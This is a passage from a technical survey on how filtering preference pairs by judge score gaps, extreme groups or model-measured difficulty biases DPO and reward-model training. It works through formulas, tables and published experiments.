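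Economists call a variable like the judge setting an "instrument". Without one, Heckman's method has to rely on the curvature of λ, but Mai and Wu point out that λ is roughly linear over a wide range.

Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured how much the instrument matters for neural networks. He generated data in which selection and outcome shared hidden noise with a correlation of 0.9, then checked how often nominal 90% prediction intervals contained new outcomes in regions where selection had left little data. The intervals from an ordinary ensemble of networks contained 64.4% of them. Heckman's two-step method reached 88.9% with an instrument but only 40.3% without one. Fitting both equations jointly without an instrument gave 84.7%, but only because the intervals were wide, and the predictions were still badly biased.

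Howe also weighted each surviving record by the inverse of its exact probability of being kept, given the observed variables. Coverage fell to 43.1%, worse than with no correction. The short responses that passed the strict judge show why. Counting each of them six times leaves their average rating at 6.53 and gives more influence to the records with the most unusual hidden merits.

Preference pairs fit the selection model most clearly when a noisy score both picks the winner and decides whether the pair is kept. Human labels can also fit if the annotators and the judge share information that the reward model lacks, such as the earlier conversation. A reward model reads the whole text, though, so fewer merits are hidden from it than in the example above. A developer would also need a version of Heckman's model for binary outcomes, a record of the discarded pairs and an instrument. Howe suggests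 that the annotator or batch that happened to handle each record might provide one.

### Keeping only the extremes

Psychologists sometimes measure a trait in many people and then study only those with the highest and lowest scores. *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach* (Preacher, Rucker and colleagues, 2005) reviews how this affects the results. If the relationship is a straight line, the raw slope stays correct, but standardised measures such as the correlation become too large, because dropping the middle spreads out the trait scores without changing the scatter around the line. With normally distributed data, a correlation of 0.5 rises to about 0.62 when only the top and bottom quarters remain.

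Filters that keep only pairs with a wide external margin inflate accuracy on held-out pairs when they are applied to the test set. If half the test pairs have a true reward difference of 0.2 and half have a difference of 2, a perfect reward model agrees with 55% of the labels on the close pairs and 88% on the wide ones, or about 72% overall. Removing the close pairs raises its accuracy to 88% without changing the model.

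For a fixed number of participants, using extreme groups makes a linear effect easier to detect. *Extreme Groups Designs* (Preacher, 2015) explains that this advantage vanishes when researchers collect data on everyone and then delete the middle, because they discard information they already have. Most preference pipelines likewise filter responses they have already sampled and scored, but they are closer to the original extreme groups design if training compute, rather than data, limits how many pairs they can use.

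Deleting the middle also hides curves. If people like medium-length answers best, comparisons between very short and very long ones can't reveal it.

Combining two extreme groups can raise reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences, even when scores within each group are less reliable than those in the middle. Preacher and colleagues found this in a model of a 15-item questionnaire when they tested a common defence of extreme groups, that scores in the middle are unreliable. Reliability was 0.42 in the middle half of the population and 0.35 in each outer quarter. When they combined the two outer quarters, it rose to 0.88, above the 0.81 for the whole population, because the two groups were far apart. The parallel with preference pairs is imperfect, since labels on close pairs are noisier under the Bradley–Terry model. Still, better agreement between judges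 after filtering is not evidence that the filter kept the pairs the judges had measured best.

### Large gaps are partly luck

A score that is extreme on one measurement tends to be less extreme on the next, a pattern known as regression to the mean. Suppose the true gaps between responses average zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the judge's error in measuring a gap has a standard deviation of 1 point. If both are normal, the expected true gap is the observed gap times 4/(4 + 1). For an observed gap of 5 points, the expected true gap is 4 points. If the error's standard deviation is 2 points instead, the expected true gap is 2.5 points.

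Some pairs pass a threshold by chance. If a judge scores two equally good responses with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1 point, the scores will differ by at least 2 points about 16% of the time, ignoring rounding. The LLM-jp-4 recipe uses 2 points as its minimum difference. Selection also makes the errors correlated with the true values. In the questionnaire model of Preacher and colleagues, the correlation between errors and true scores was −0.62 among the top quarter of scorers, because people with lower true scores needed larger positive errors to get in.

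Standard DPO ignores the size of the external margin, so the overestimate affects it only because some selected pairs have the wrong winner and others have a true margin below the threshold. Methods that train on the size of the margin would learn from the overestimate directly. Scoring the selected pairs again removes the overestimate due to random error, but not a judge's consistent bias, such as a bias toward long answers, which will appear in both scores.

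### Weighting the survivors

The weights that could correct for the bullet veto are an example of inverse-probability weighting, a general method that counts a record with a one-in-ten chance of passing the filter as ten such records.

Suppose a team has 1,000 pairs and wants to know how often people prefer the longer response. The longer response wins in 50% of the 600 close pairs and 80% of the 400 wide pairs, so the true overall rate is 62%. The filter keeps every wide pair and a random share of the close ones.

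| Close pairs kept | Weight of each | Estimate, on average | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (10%) | 1 (no correction) | 76% | – |
| 60 (10%) | 10 | 62% | 4 points |
| 12 (2%) | 50 | 62% | 9 points |
| None | – | 80% | – |

At 10% retention, the sample contains 30 wins for the longer response among the close pairs and 320 among the wide ones. Weighting each close pair by 10 gives 30 × 10 + 320 = 620 wins out of 1,000. At 2% retention, the weighted estimate is still right on average, but 12 close pairs have to represent 600, so the estimate is noisier. Flattening the weights, for instance by taking their square roots, reduces the noise but leaves some of the bias. In the 10% case, it gives the longer response a win rate of about 70%.

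If no close pairs survive, there are none to reweight. The longer response might have won all of them or none, so the true figure could be anywhere between 32% and 92%. The method therefore requires positivity, meaning that every relevant pair must have a keep probability above zero. A hard threshold violates this requirement, but keeping a small random share of the rejected pairs and recording the share restores it.

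The probability must also account for everything the filter used, including the label if the filter depended on it. Howe's weights failed because they left out the hidden noise. The developers of a preference pipeline can meet this requirement more easily than an economist can, because they wrote the rule and can store the scores it used.

The same condition applies in other fields. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) uses the weights to estimate how hiring managers would rate all applicants from their ratings of shortlisted ones. This estimate works only if there is some noise in the shortlisting. *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (Ovaisi, Ahsan and colleagues, 2020) considers search engines that show only the top results. Items below the cut-off have no chance of a click, so no weight can correct for their absence. The paper instead adapts Heckman's method,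 which replaces the missing observations with assumptions about how selection works.

No language dataset can satisfy positivity literally, because none covers every possible pair of texts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with a weaker condition, which they call latent positivity. If a limited set of features determines the reward, the data need only cover every combination of those features. A limit on length ratios violates even this condition, since it removes all comparisons between very short and very long answers. The Bradley–Terry model may still recover those comparisons by adding the reward difference between short and medium answers to the difference between medium and long ones. This inference depends on the assumption that rewards add up in this way.

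### Corrections for preference data

*Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring* (2026) notes that inverse weighting is common in recommender systems. Little comparable work exists on preference pairs, and none of the studies below corrects for a rule that discards pairs.

The closest is by Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers usually train a reward model on responses from an early version of a language model, then use it to train later versions, whose responses look different. Ackermann and colleagues treat this as covariate shift with a misspecified reward model. They weight each pair by how likely the current model is to write both responses, relative to the early model:

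$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_w|x)\,\pi_{\text{now}}(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{early}}(y_w|x)\,\pi_{\text{early}}(y_l|x)}$$

They periodically retrain the reward model with these weights, without collecting new labels. On a summarisation task and a chatbot task, the resulting language models did better than those trained with DPO or with standard reinforcement learning from a fixed reward model.

Applying the method to filters would require some changes. In the original setting, the probability that y_w beats y_l cancels out of the weight, because changing the language model doesn't change people's preferences between two given texts. If a filter depended on the winner, the weight would have to include the keep probability for that outcome. Positivity is also easier to satisfy in the original setting, since a language model gives every text some probability, while a threshold sets the keep probability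 to exactly zero for the pairs it excludes. The method's bound on the reward model's error grows in proportion to the largest possible weight, so a team that retained 2% of its rejected pairs would have a much looser guarantee than one that retained 10%.

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) also reweights preference data instead of discarding pairs, to remove biases from a reward model, such as a preference for longer responses. This preference is already present in open datasets where the longer response wins 56–63% of the time. The method chooses weights that push the trained model towards a desired behaviour. These weights are not the inverse of each pair's probability of being kept, so they don't reconstruct the data as it was before selection.

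A test on a different kind of language-model data suggests that simple weights can leave most of the selection bias in place. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) examines studies that test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful but keep only the cases with a correct final answer. The true rate of compliance with the faithfulness test, known from the full data, was 50.7%, but the rate among correct answers was about 58%. Weighting by the probability of a correct answer, estimated from the number of reasoning steps, lowered the figure to 56.4%, which removed 23% of the gap. A more flexible estimate of that probability lowered it to 55.5%, which removed 34%. No weight in the simpler version exceeded 3.83, so a few extreme weights can't explain the shortfall. More likely, the number of steps captures only part of what makes an answer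 correct, and the rest is related to faithfulness.

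## Keeping only pairs with a large reward gap

Many recipes keep a preference pair only if its external margin exceeds a threshold τ. The effect on the learned reward depends on where the labels come from.

Filtering by reward gap changes only the weights of the remaining pairs if people supply the labels and an independent judge measures the gap. It also changes the log-odds if the label and the gap come from the same noisy scores, as in LLM-jp-4's recipe.

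Other teams start from existing labels and compute a signed margin, the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The margin is negative when the judge scores the rejected response higher, so any positive threshold removes pairs whose labels conflict with the judge's scores. This can remove a lot of data, because *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that an independent reward model's scores conflicted with a notable share of the labels in open DPO datasets, across most kinds of task. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025), which filters safety data, instead defines the gap as the absolute difference between two risk scores. That condition alone would also pass a pair whose preferred response is the riskier one, though a separate cap limits how risky that response can be.

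### A threshold on a noisy score

Suppose y is better than y′ by a true gap of Δ, measured in log-odds. A judge observes Δ + ε, where ε is a random error drawn from the standard logistic distribution. The pipeline labels y the winner if the observed gap is positive, which happens with probability σ(Δ). Without a filter, the labels therefore follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true gap Δ.

Now the pipeline keeps the pair only if one response leads by more than τ. The probability that y does so is 1/(1 + e^(τ−Δ)), and the probability that y′ does so is 1/(1 + e^(τ+Δ)). Dividing one by the other gives the odds on y among the kept pairs:

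$$\text{log-odds after filtering} = \ln\frac{1+e^{\Delta+\tau}}{1+e^{\tau-\Delta}}$$

| Threshold τ | True gap 0.5: log-odds after filtering | Share kept | True gap 2: log-odds after filtering | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 100% | 2.00 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 56% | 2.74 | 78% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 26% | 3.33 | 52% |
| 4 | 0.98 | 4% | 3.88 | 12% |

With a true gap Δ of 0.5 and a threshold τ of 2, y wins 71% of the kept pairs instead of 62%. To clear the threshold, y needs an error of at least τ − Δ in its favour, while y′ needs one of at least τ + Δ in its own, which is 2Δ larger. Far out in the tail of the logistic distribution, each extra unit makes an error less likely by a factor of e, so the log-odds of y winning approach 2Δ as τ grows. The filter can therefore at most double the gap implied by y's win rate.

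The limit depends on the shape of the error distribution. With normally distributed errors of the same spread, a true gap of 0.5 becomes 0.89 at τ = 2 and 1.41 at τ = 4, and it keeps growing as the threshold τ rises.

The filter also stretches gaps unevenly. A small gap nearly doubles at a high threshold, but a gap far larger than τ grows only by about τ. If A beats B by 2, B beats C by 2 and A beats C by 4, a threshold of 2 turns these gaps into 3.33, 3.33 and 5.88. The first two now add up to 6.65 rather than 5.88, so no reward fits all three and the data no longer fit the Bradley–Terry model.

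A pipeline normally scores each pair once, so the formula describes a large group of pairs with the same true gap. It applies to a network only to the extent that the network can't predict the judge's errors from the text. Predictable errors, such as overrating long answers, become part of the learned reward.

### Shrinkage and inflation

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Less is More* that inflated rewards are useful because they counteract the shrinkage caused by label noise. In their model, one response beats another with probability σ(Δ + ζ), where Δ is the true reward gap and ζ is an error from a careless annotator or a flawed reward model. If Δ = 1 and ζ is equally likely to be +2 or −2, the better response wins 95% of the time in one case and 27% in the other. The average is 61%, compared with 73% without the error, so the best-fitting gap falls from 1 to 0.45, an effect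 they call parameter shrinkage. With extremely large errors, the labels become coin flips and the best-fitting reward is zero everywhere.

Keeping only pairs with a large measured reward gap should then inflate the parameters again. The labels on these pairs are less likely to be reversed, and the errors in their measured rewards tend to favour the winner, an example of regression to the mean.

This argument gives only the direction of each effect, but the threshold formula gives a size in one simple case. If the judge's logistic errors are s times as large as the Bradley–Terry model implies, the learned gap without a filter is Δ/s. A very high threshold doubles it to 2Δ/s.

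- If s = 1, the labels were already right, and any threshold overshoots.
- If s lies between 1 and 2, some threshold cancels the shrinkage. For close pairs, it is the one that keeps a share 2 − s of them, so half of them when s = 1.5.
- If s is above 2, no threshold is enough. At s = 3, the learned gap reaches at most two thirds of the true one.

Developers rarely know s, and it probably varies with the kind of prompt. A judge may be far more reliable on arithmetic than on poetry, so a single threshold could make rewards too large for one and too small for the other.

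Even perfect cancellation might have little advantage over lowering β. Multiplying every reward by the same factor doesn't change the ranking of responses, and in DPO, doubling all the target gaps has the same effect on the ideal model as halving β. If shrinkage were the only problem, a team could keep all its pairs and lower β instead.

Overshooting is a practical risk. Deng and colleagues point out that if the model can predict every winner, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its rewards, so training needs regularisation or an early stop. A signed-margin filter brings the data closer to this condition by keeping pairs whose winners are easier to predict. In one test, they trained two models on 6,000 wide-margin pairs with β = 0.01. Both models sometimes produced repeated or chaotic text, and their win rates fell by more than 10 points. For the Mistral model, the log-probability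 of chosen responses fell from about −400 to −1,400 and that of rejected ones from −600 to −4,600. The implicit margin therefore reached about 30, far above the margin of 5 that already means 99% certainty. A lower learning rate or a single pass over the data avoided the collapse. Deng and colleagues blame the small β, so the filter was at most part of the cause.

Reward models can overfit wide-gap pairs too. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, a dataset of dialogues that people compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. They sorted the pairs by the signed reward gap averaged across these models, then trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data. On the tenth with the widest gaps, training loss quickly fell to almost zero while validation loss rose, and the resulting model was not the most accurate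 of the ten new models. Label smoothing, which trains the model as if a small fraction of the labels were wrong, improved it.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, measured inflation more directly. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, ranked the pairs by the absolute reward gap it gave them, and trained new reward models on the top 40% to 90%. As the filter tightened, the new models assigned higher average probabilities to the recorded winners in a test set, but their accuracy hardly changed. Lin and colleagues count this as an improvement, which is true only if the models were already underconfident, since a well-calibrated model's average probability should match its accuracy. Filtering by an independent judge's absolute gap would not have changed the log-odds, but these gaps came from a model trained on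 the same labels, which it may partly have memorised.

Lin and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to prefer wide gaps. The training loss counts only the recorded winner of each pair, while an ideal loss would weight both possible outcomes by their probabilities. They calculate that the squared difference between the two losses is smallest when gaps are wide and consistent. But their formula multiplies two averages, which hides the difference for individual pairs. If the model's gap d is correct, the difference for one pair is d(1 − σ(d)). This peaks at a gap of about 1.3 and is zero for an exact tie, so the argument gives no reason to drop the closest pairs.

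### Experiments with selected subsets

Deng and colleagues compared selection rules on the datasets TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts), HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. They computed external margins with Skywork, an 8-billion-parameter reward model. For implicit margins, they trained a small Llama model with DPO on 2,000 random pairs and compared it with its starting point. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 pairs at a time, choosing pairs with the most positive margins, margins near zero or the most negative margins. The table shows the win rates as judged by GPT-4.

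| Training pairs | TL;DR | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| External margin: most positive | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| External margin: near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| External margin: most negative | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| Implicit margin: most positive | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Implicit margin: near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Implicit margin: most negative | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
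| Both margins combined (BeeS) | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| Whole dataset | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Models trained on pairs with margins near zero did worse than models trained on random pairs in all six comparisons. Models trained on the pairs with the most negative margins did much worse still, which suggests that those pairs were often mislabeled. The training loss fell about as fast on these pairs as on the most positive ones, so a team that watched only the loss would not notice the problem.

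Wide margins were less dependable. On HH-RLHF, selecting the pairs with the widest external margins did 2 points worse than random selection. Deng and colleagues suggest this was because the dialogues were unlike Skywork's training data, but the difference was eight of 400 test prompts, which could easily be chance. The result was clearer on TL;DR, where selecting the widest implicit margins did almost 16 points worse than random selection.

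The comparison with the whole dataset is harder to interpret. Each run made two passes over its data, so runs on the whole datasets processed 31 to 46 times as many pairs as runs on the subsets. On TL;DR, training on 2,000 random pairs beat training on the whole dataset by about 10 points, so some of a small subset's advantage may come from shorter training. Deng and colleagues ran each experiment once.

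External and implicit margins had only a weak correlation, and pairs with large positive implicit margins often had strongly negative external ones. BeeS, the method Deng and colleagues propose, therefore combines them. It converts each margin to a score between 0 and 1, treats the scores as independent probabilities that the label is right, and calculates a joint probability:

$$P = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

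Two scores of 0.7 combine to give 0.84, while scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.69. A margin of −2 or lower counts as a probability of zero, which excludes the pair unless the other score is exactly 1.

BeeS was the only rule that did well on all three datasets. In a larger test, Deng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B models on 6,000 pairs, about 10% of the full dataset, taken either from UltraFeedback or from a version of it with responses sampled from Llama. They scored the models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a reference model. After a statistical correction for length, BeeS beat the whole dataset in all four settings, by 1.4 to 4.1 points, but it beat the better of the two single margins by only 0.2 to 1.3 points. Selecting by the external margin alone beat the whole dataset in both settings with Llama's responses but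 did worse than the whole dataset in both settings with the original responses.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, also found that external and implicit margins often give contradictory ratings of the same data. They select pairs whose external margin is far above the current model's implicit margin, whereas BeeS favors pairs where both margins are large. The two methods use the implicit margin for different purposes. BeeS takes it from a separate small model as a second check on the label, while Huang and colleagues use it to estimate what the current model has yet to learn, much as a difficulty filter does.

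Lin and colleagues tested their reward models by using them to train language models with reinforcement learning. For three models, the best filters kept 40% to 60% of HH-RLHF and raised GPT-4 win rates by 5 to 11 points compared with using the full dataset. The researchers picked the best share for each model from these same results, which makes the gains look larger. Performance generally fell when the filter became too strict, which they suggest happened because the remaining preferences were too simple.

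Part of the benefit in these experiments probably comes from removing mislabeled pairs. Wang and colleagues found that the average gap was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs. Reward models trained on the fifth of the data with the lowest gaps did worse than random guessing on the validation set, and flipping the labels in that fifth improved them. Removing only the pairs with negative gaps might therefore give much of the benefit, but none of these experiments compares that rule with a high threshold.

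### A wide gap or a good chosen response

A gap filter also tends to select pairs whose chosen responses are better. Suppose a judge's scores for two responses are independent normal draws with the same spread and an average of 5. For a given gap g, the chosen response scores 5 + g/2 on average and the rejected one 5 − g/2. Increasing the gap from 1 to 3 raises the average chosen score from 5.5 to 6.5. A model trained on the wide-gap pairs might improve just because it learned from better answers.

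Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, tried to separate the effect of the reward gap from the effect of the chosen response's quality. They scored UltraFeedback responses with a reward model and built four datasets, which combined large or small gaps with high- or low-quality chosen responses. For two more datasets, they kept the chosen responses of an existing set and replaced the rejected ones to change the gap. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each dataset with DPO and averaged the results of three runs.

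| Dataset | Average reward of chosen response | Average gap | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality, large gap | −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| Same chosen responses, smaller gap | −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| High quality, small gap | −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| Same chosen responses, larger gap | −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
| Low quality, large gap | −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| Low quality, small gap | −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

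Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap roughly constant added 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen responses identical added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Larger gaps seemed to add 3.0 to 4.6 points in the four original datasets, but the datasets with larger gaps also had better chosen responses. Per unit of reward, improving the chosen response added roughly 3 to 16 times as many points as widening the gap.

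Another of their experiments gave a similar result. When the rejected response was the worst available, raising the chosen response from low quality to the best improved the UltraFeedback score from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen response was the best, lowering the rejected response from high quality to the worst improved the score from 33.6% to 36.5%. The gap does seem to have some effect here, since the score rose at every step.

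Pan and colleagues explain the asymmetry with the same ratio of chosen to rejected distributions that Pukdee and colleagues derived. If chosen responses almost never contain gibberish, the trained model will avoid gibberish whether it makes up 10% or 40% of the rejected responses. A gap filter violates the derivation's assumption that chosen and rejected responses are independent given the prompt, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the theory.

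*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) reports similar results. GPT-4o rated responses from 0 to 6, and the study tested minimum gaps of 1 to 5 points over three rounds of training on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The chosen responses averaged between 5.8 and 6.0 at every setting, so a stricter filter could widen the gap only by selecting worse rejected responses.

| Minimum gap | Pairs selected | Average rejected rating | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled |
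|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 3.70 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 3.39 | 37.7% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 2.01 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.42 | 37.4% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 0.92 | 38.1% |

The win rate moved by only 2.4 points while the number of pairs fell by a factor of 82. The number of training steps changed with the number of pairs, and each setting had only one run, so these figures could hide a real effect of a few points. The sweep also had no run without a filter.

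The Delta Learning Hypothesis, which underlies some of Olmo 3's preference data, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that gains depend more on the gap than on the quality of the chosen response. The two findings may apply to different ranges of gap size. Pan and colleagues never tested an average gap below 1.34, and they accept that DPO learns little when chosen and rejected responses are nearly alike. A moderate gap may be enough for the model to learn which way to change, after which better chosen responses matter more. No experiment here varies both gap size and chosen-response quality widely enough to confirm this.

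A stricter threshold can also make learning less data-efficient. According to Pukdee and colleagues, how efficiently a model learns from comparisons depends on the size of the margins and the connectivity of the data. A gap filter increases the margins, but it may reduce connectivity by removing comparisons that link responses of similar quality. If the aim is high-quality chosen responses, a minimum score for those responses selects for quality directly and allows a lower gap threshold.

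### A target margin instead of a cut-off

A hard cut-off gives full weight to a pair just above the threshold and none to a pair just below it. Some methods instead put a target margin γ into the loss, which becomes −log σ(d − γ), where d is the implicit margin. SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, uses the same γ for every pair. Its implicit reward is β times the average log-probability per token.

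A fixed target margin inflates rewards too. If y is preferred to y′ with log-odds L, the gap d that minimises the loss satisfies

$$L = \ln\frac{1+e^{d-\gamma}}{1+e^{-d-\gamma}}$$

This is the noisy-threshold formula with −γ in place of τ, but here the learned gap is the unknown. With γ = 1, a pair whose labels split 60 to 40 gets a learned gap of 0.73 instead of 0.41. Small gaps grow by a factor of (1 + e^γ)/2, which increases without limit as γ increases.

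*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced γ-PO, which gives each pair its own target margin and updates it during training. Pairs with a larger implicit margin get a larger target, and a penalty keeps the targets from drifting too far apart. A pair's weight in each gradient step is proportional to σ(γ − d), where γ is its target and d is its implicit margin, so the larger targets shift some weight from close pairs to wide ones. The comparison below uses invented targets and, for simplicity, applies the cut-off to the implicit margin.

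| Implicit margin d | Weight with γ = 1 for all pairs | Weight with per-pair targets | Weight with γ = 1 and a cut-off at d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.95 | 0.92 (γ = 0.5) | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.57 (γ = 0.5) | 0 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.38 (γ = 1.5) | 0.27 |

The close pair keeps most of its influence, so the model can still learn from it. But a pair with a margin of −2, which may have the wrong label, also keeps almost its full weight. A signed cut-off would remove that pair, along with any correctly labelled pairs that the model has not yet learned.

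Sun and colleagues combined γ-PO with SimPO on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The average score on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, another benchmark with a GPT-4 judge, rose by 2.1 to 5.8 points. When they randomly flipped 20% of the training labels for the Mistral model, SimPO's average fell from 26.9 to 23.1, and the γ-PO version's average fell from 29.0 to 24.7. The γ-PO version still scored higher but lost slightly more, so the test doesn't show greater resistance to wrong labels.

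The theoretical argument for γ-PO's robustness is also weak. The argument is that γ-PO is related to label smoothing and smooths ambiguous pairs more. But in the formula used to support this, a pair whose target is lowered below the baseline gets a negative smoothing rate whenever its implicit margin is positive. The formula also assumes that the change in target is much smaller than the implicit margin, which is not true of the closest pairs.

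Sun and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison with filtering when they test γ-PO against β-DPO, which filters out ambiguous pairs and adjusts β during training. When applied to standard DPO, γ-PO averaged 0.5 to 4.1 points higher than β-DPO on three of the four models, but 0.9 points lower on Llama. Because β-DPO also adjusts β, these results don't isolate the effect of discarding pairs.

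A margin in the loss still needs tuning to the data. *ξ-DPO* (2026) uses one to reduce the weight of pairs whose gap is already large, and sets it from the distribution of gaps under the initial model. Setting the margin at the 99.9th percentile gave 0.45 on a Mistral dataset and 0.90 on a Llama 3 dataset. On another Llama 3 dataset, with smaller gaps, the same percentile was too high. The model began to repeat itself, and its performance dropped sharply.

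## Filtering by how hard a pair is for the model

A difficulty filter uses a signal from the model itself, such as its loss on the pair, so it may keep a pair for one model and discard it for another. A judge's score gap doesn't depend on which model a developer trains. Researchers disagree about which pairs to keep. One method from 2025 discards the hardest half of the data and another keeps only the hardest tenth, and researchers reported better models with both.

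### Measuring difficulty

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) measured when a model learns a held-out pair by recording the training step after which the pair's implicit margin, d, stayed above 0.4. Four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, each trained on ten different subsets of the data, learned 300 test pairs in much the same order. Finding the step at which a model learns a pair means checking the model after every update, so the team switched to a measure that takes less compute, the DPO loss −log σ(d) on a held-out pair. For each model, the two measures had a correlation of 0.92 or 0.93.

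The loss falls as the implicit margin d rises, so sorting pairs from low to high loss under one model is the same as sorting them from high to low implicit margin. The rice pair has an implicit margin of 0.4 and a loss of 0.51. If the judge had preferred B, the margin would be −0.4 and the loss 0.91.

Another measure, influence, estimates how much training on one pair would help on a separate validation set. Testing this directly would mean retraining the model once for every pair. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, use a standard approximation:

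$$\text{influence} \approx g_{\text{val}} \cdot g_{\text{pair}}$$

Here g_pair is the gradient of the loss on the pair, and g_val is the average gradient over the validation pairs. A positive product means a small training step on the pair also lowers the validation loss. In DPO, the size of g_pair scales with the pair's weight σ(−d), while its direction depends on the two texts.

All of these measures are calculated from the model's own probabilities. They change with the starting model, with β and with the data the model has already trained on.

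Held-out loss and the signed implicit margin also depend on which response won, so filtering by them changes the log-odds in the remaining data. Suppose 100 similar pairs each contain a concise answer and a chatty one, and annotators prefer the concise answer in 80 of them. A scoring model gives the concise answer a margin of 1 over the chatty one in every pair. The loss is then 0.31 on the 80 pairs the concise answer won and 1.31 on the other 20. A filter that keeps low-loss pairs may leave only the 80, while a filter that keeps the smallest signed margins may leave only the 20. The odds in favor of the concise answer, originally 4 to 1, would become infinite under the first filter and zero under the second. Real margins vary from pair to pair, which makes the effect weaker, but the first filter still favors labels that agree with the scoring model and the second favors labels that disagree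 with it.

### Dropping the hardest pairs

Gao and colleagues call their method Selective DPO. It works as follows:

1. Split the dataset at random into two halves and train a copy of the starting model on each half with standard DPO.
2. Do this three times with new random splits, which gives six trained copies.
3. Score each pair with the three copies that did not train on it, and average the three losses.
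4. Rank the pairs by average loss and keep the easiest half.
5. Train the starting model on these pairs with DPO, from easiest to hardest.

The six copies, which the team calls reference models, are separate from the frozen reference model in the DPO loss. Training them takes the equivalent of three passes over the full dataset, so the filter uses more compute than it saves unless the developers reuse its ranking.

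On AlpacaEval 2.0, a Mistral 7B model trained with Selective DPO had a win rate of 28.9%, compared with 12.5% with standard DPO. For a Llama 3 8B model, the win rates were 25.3% and 15.5%. After correcting for response length, the gains were 12.0 points for Mistral and 6.7 points for Llama. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to favour longer responses.

The standard DPO scores in this comparison come from an earlier paper, but the paper also reports a more controlled test with four models, two datasets and three random seeds. In that test, training on the filtered data used the learning rate tuned for standard DPO. Training on the easier pairs did better than standard DPO for every model on both datasets. Shuffling those pairs gave about the same result as sorting them, so most of the benefit came from leaving the hard pairs out.

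Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) later reran Selective DPO in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, using the held-out losses that Gao's team had released and GPT-4.1 as the judge, and got less favourable results. For Llama 3 8B, the method raised the raw win rate from 16.8% to 30.4%, but the length-controlled rate fell from 9.4% to 8.9%. For Mistral, the length-controlled rate fell from 5.1% to 3.9%. Longer answers may therefore account for much of the method's advantage, at least with some judges.

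### Are hard pairs just mislabelled?

Gao and colleagues sorted a dataset of 7,000 pairs by held-out loss and flipped the labels of the hardest 40%. This should have helped if most of those pairs were mislabelled, but performance still dropped when training reached them. Neither mixing random pairs into every batch nor changing the learning rate prevented the drop.

The flipping test doesn't rule out label errors in a minority of the hard pairs, because flipping all the pairs would then create more wrong labels than it corrected. A more selective test on UltraFeedback flipped only the labels that a separate reward model flagged as wrong. This raised the length-controlled win rate by 0.3 points for Mistral and 0.9 for Llama, far less than Selective DPO did. Label errors that the reward model could detect therefore explain little of Selective DPO's gain. Still, the paper describes the very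 hardest pairs as likely mislabelled, and in two of its three examples the label is wrong.

Gao and colleagues prefer another explanation, that hard pairs exceed the model's capacity. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on pairs sorted from easy to hard and fitted a curve to the win rates. Performance peaked after the easiest 64% of the data for the model with 3 billion parameters, 71% for the model with 7 billion and 81% for the model with 14 billion. Using more of the data also meant training for longer, so the trend could partly reflect how long each model can train before it deteriorates.

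Capacity in this sense may not depend on model size. In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured the difficulty of prompts instead of pairs, using the average reward of ten sampled responses. An 8-billion-parameter Tulu model trained on the hardest quarter of UltraFeedback prompts had a length-controlled win rate of 24.2%, compared with an average of 29.5% when trained on random sets of the same size from the other prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the figures were almost equal, at 34.3% and 34.8%. The two models have the same number of parameters, so the difference more likely comes from their earlier training.

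### Keeping the smallest margins

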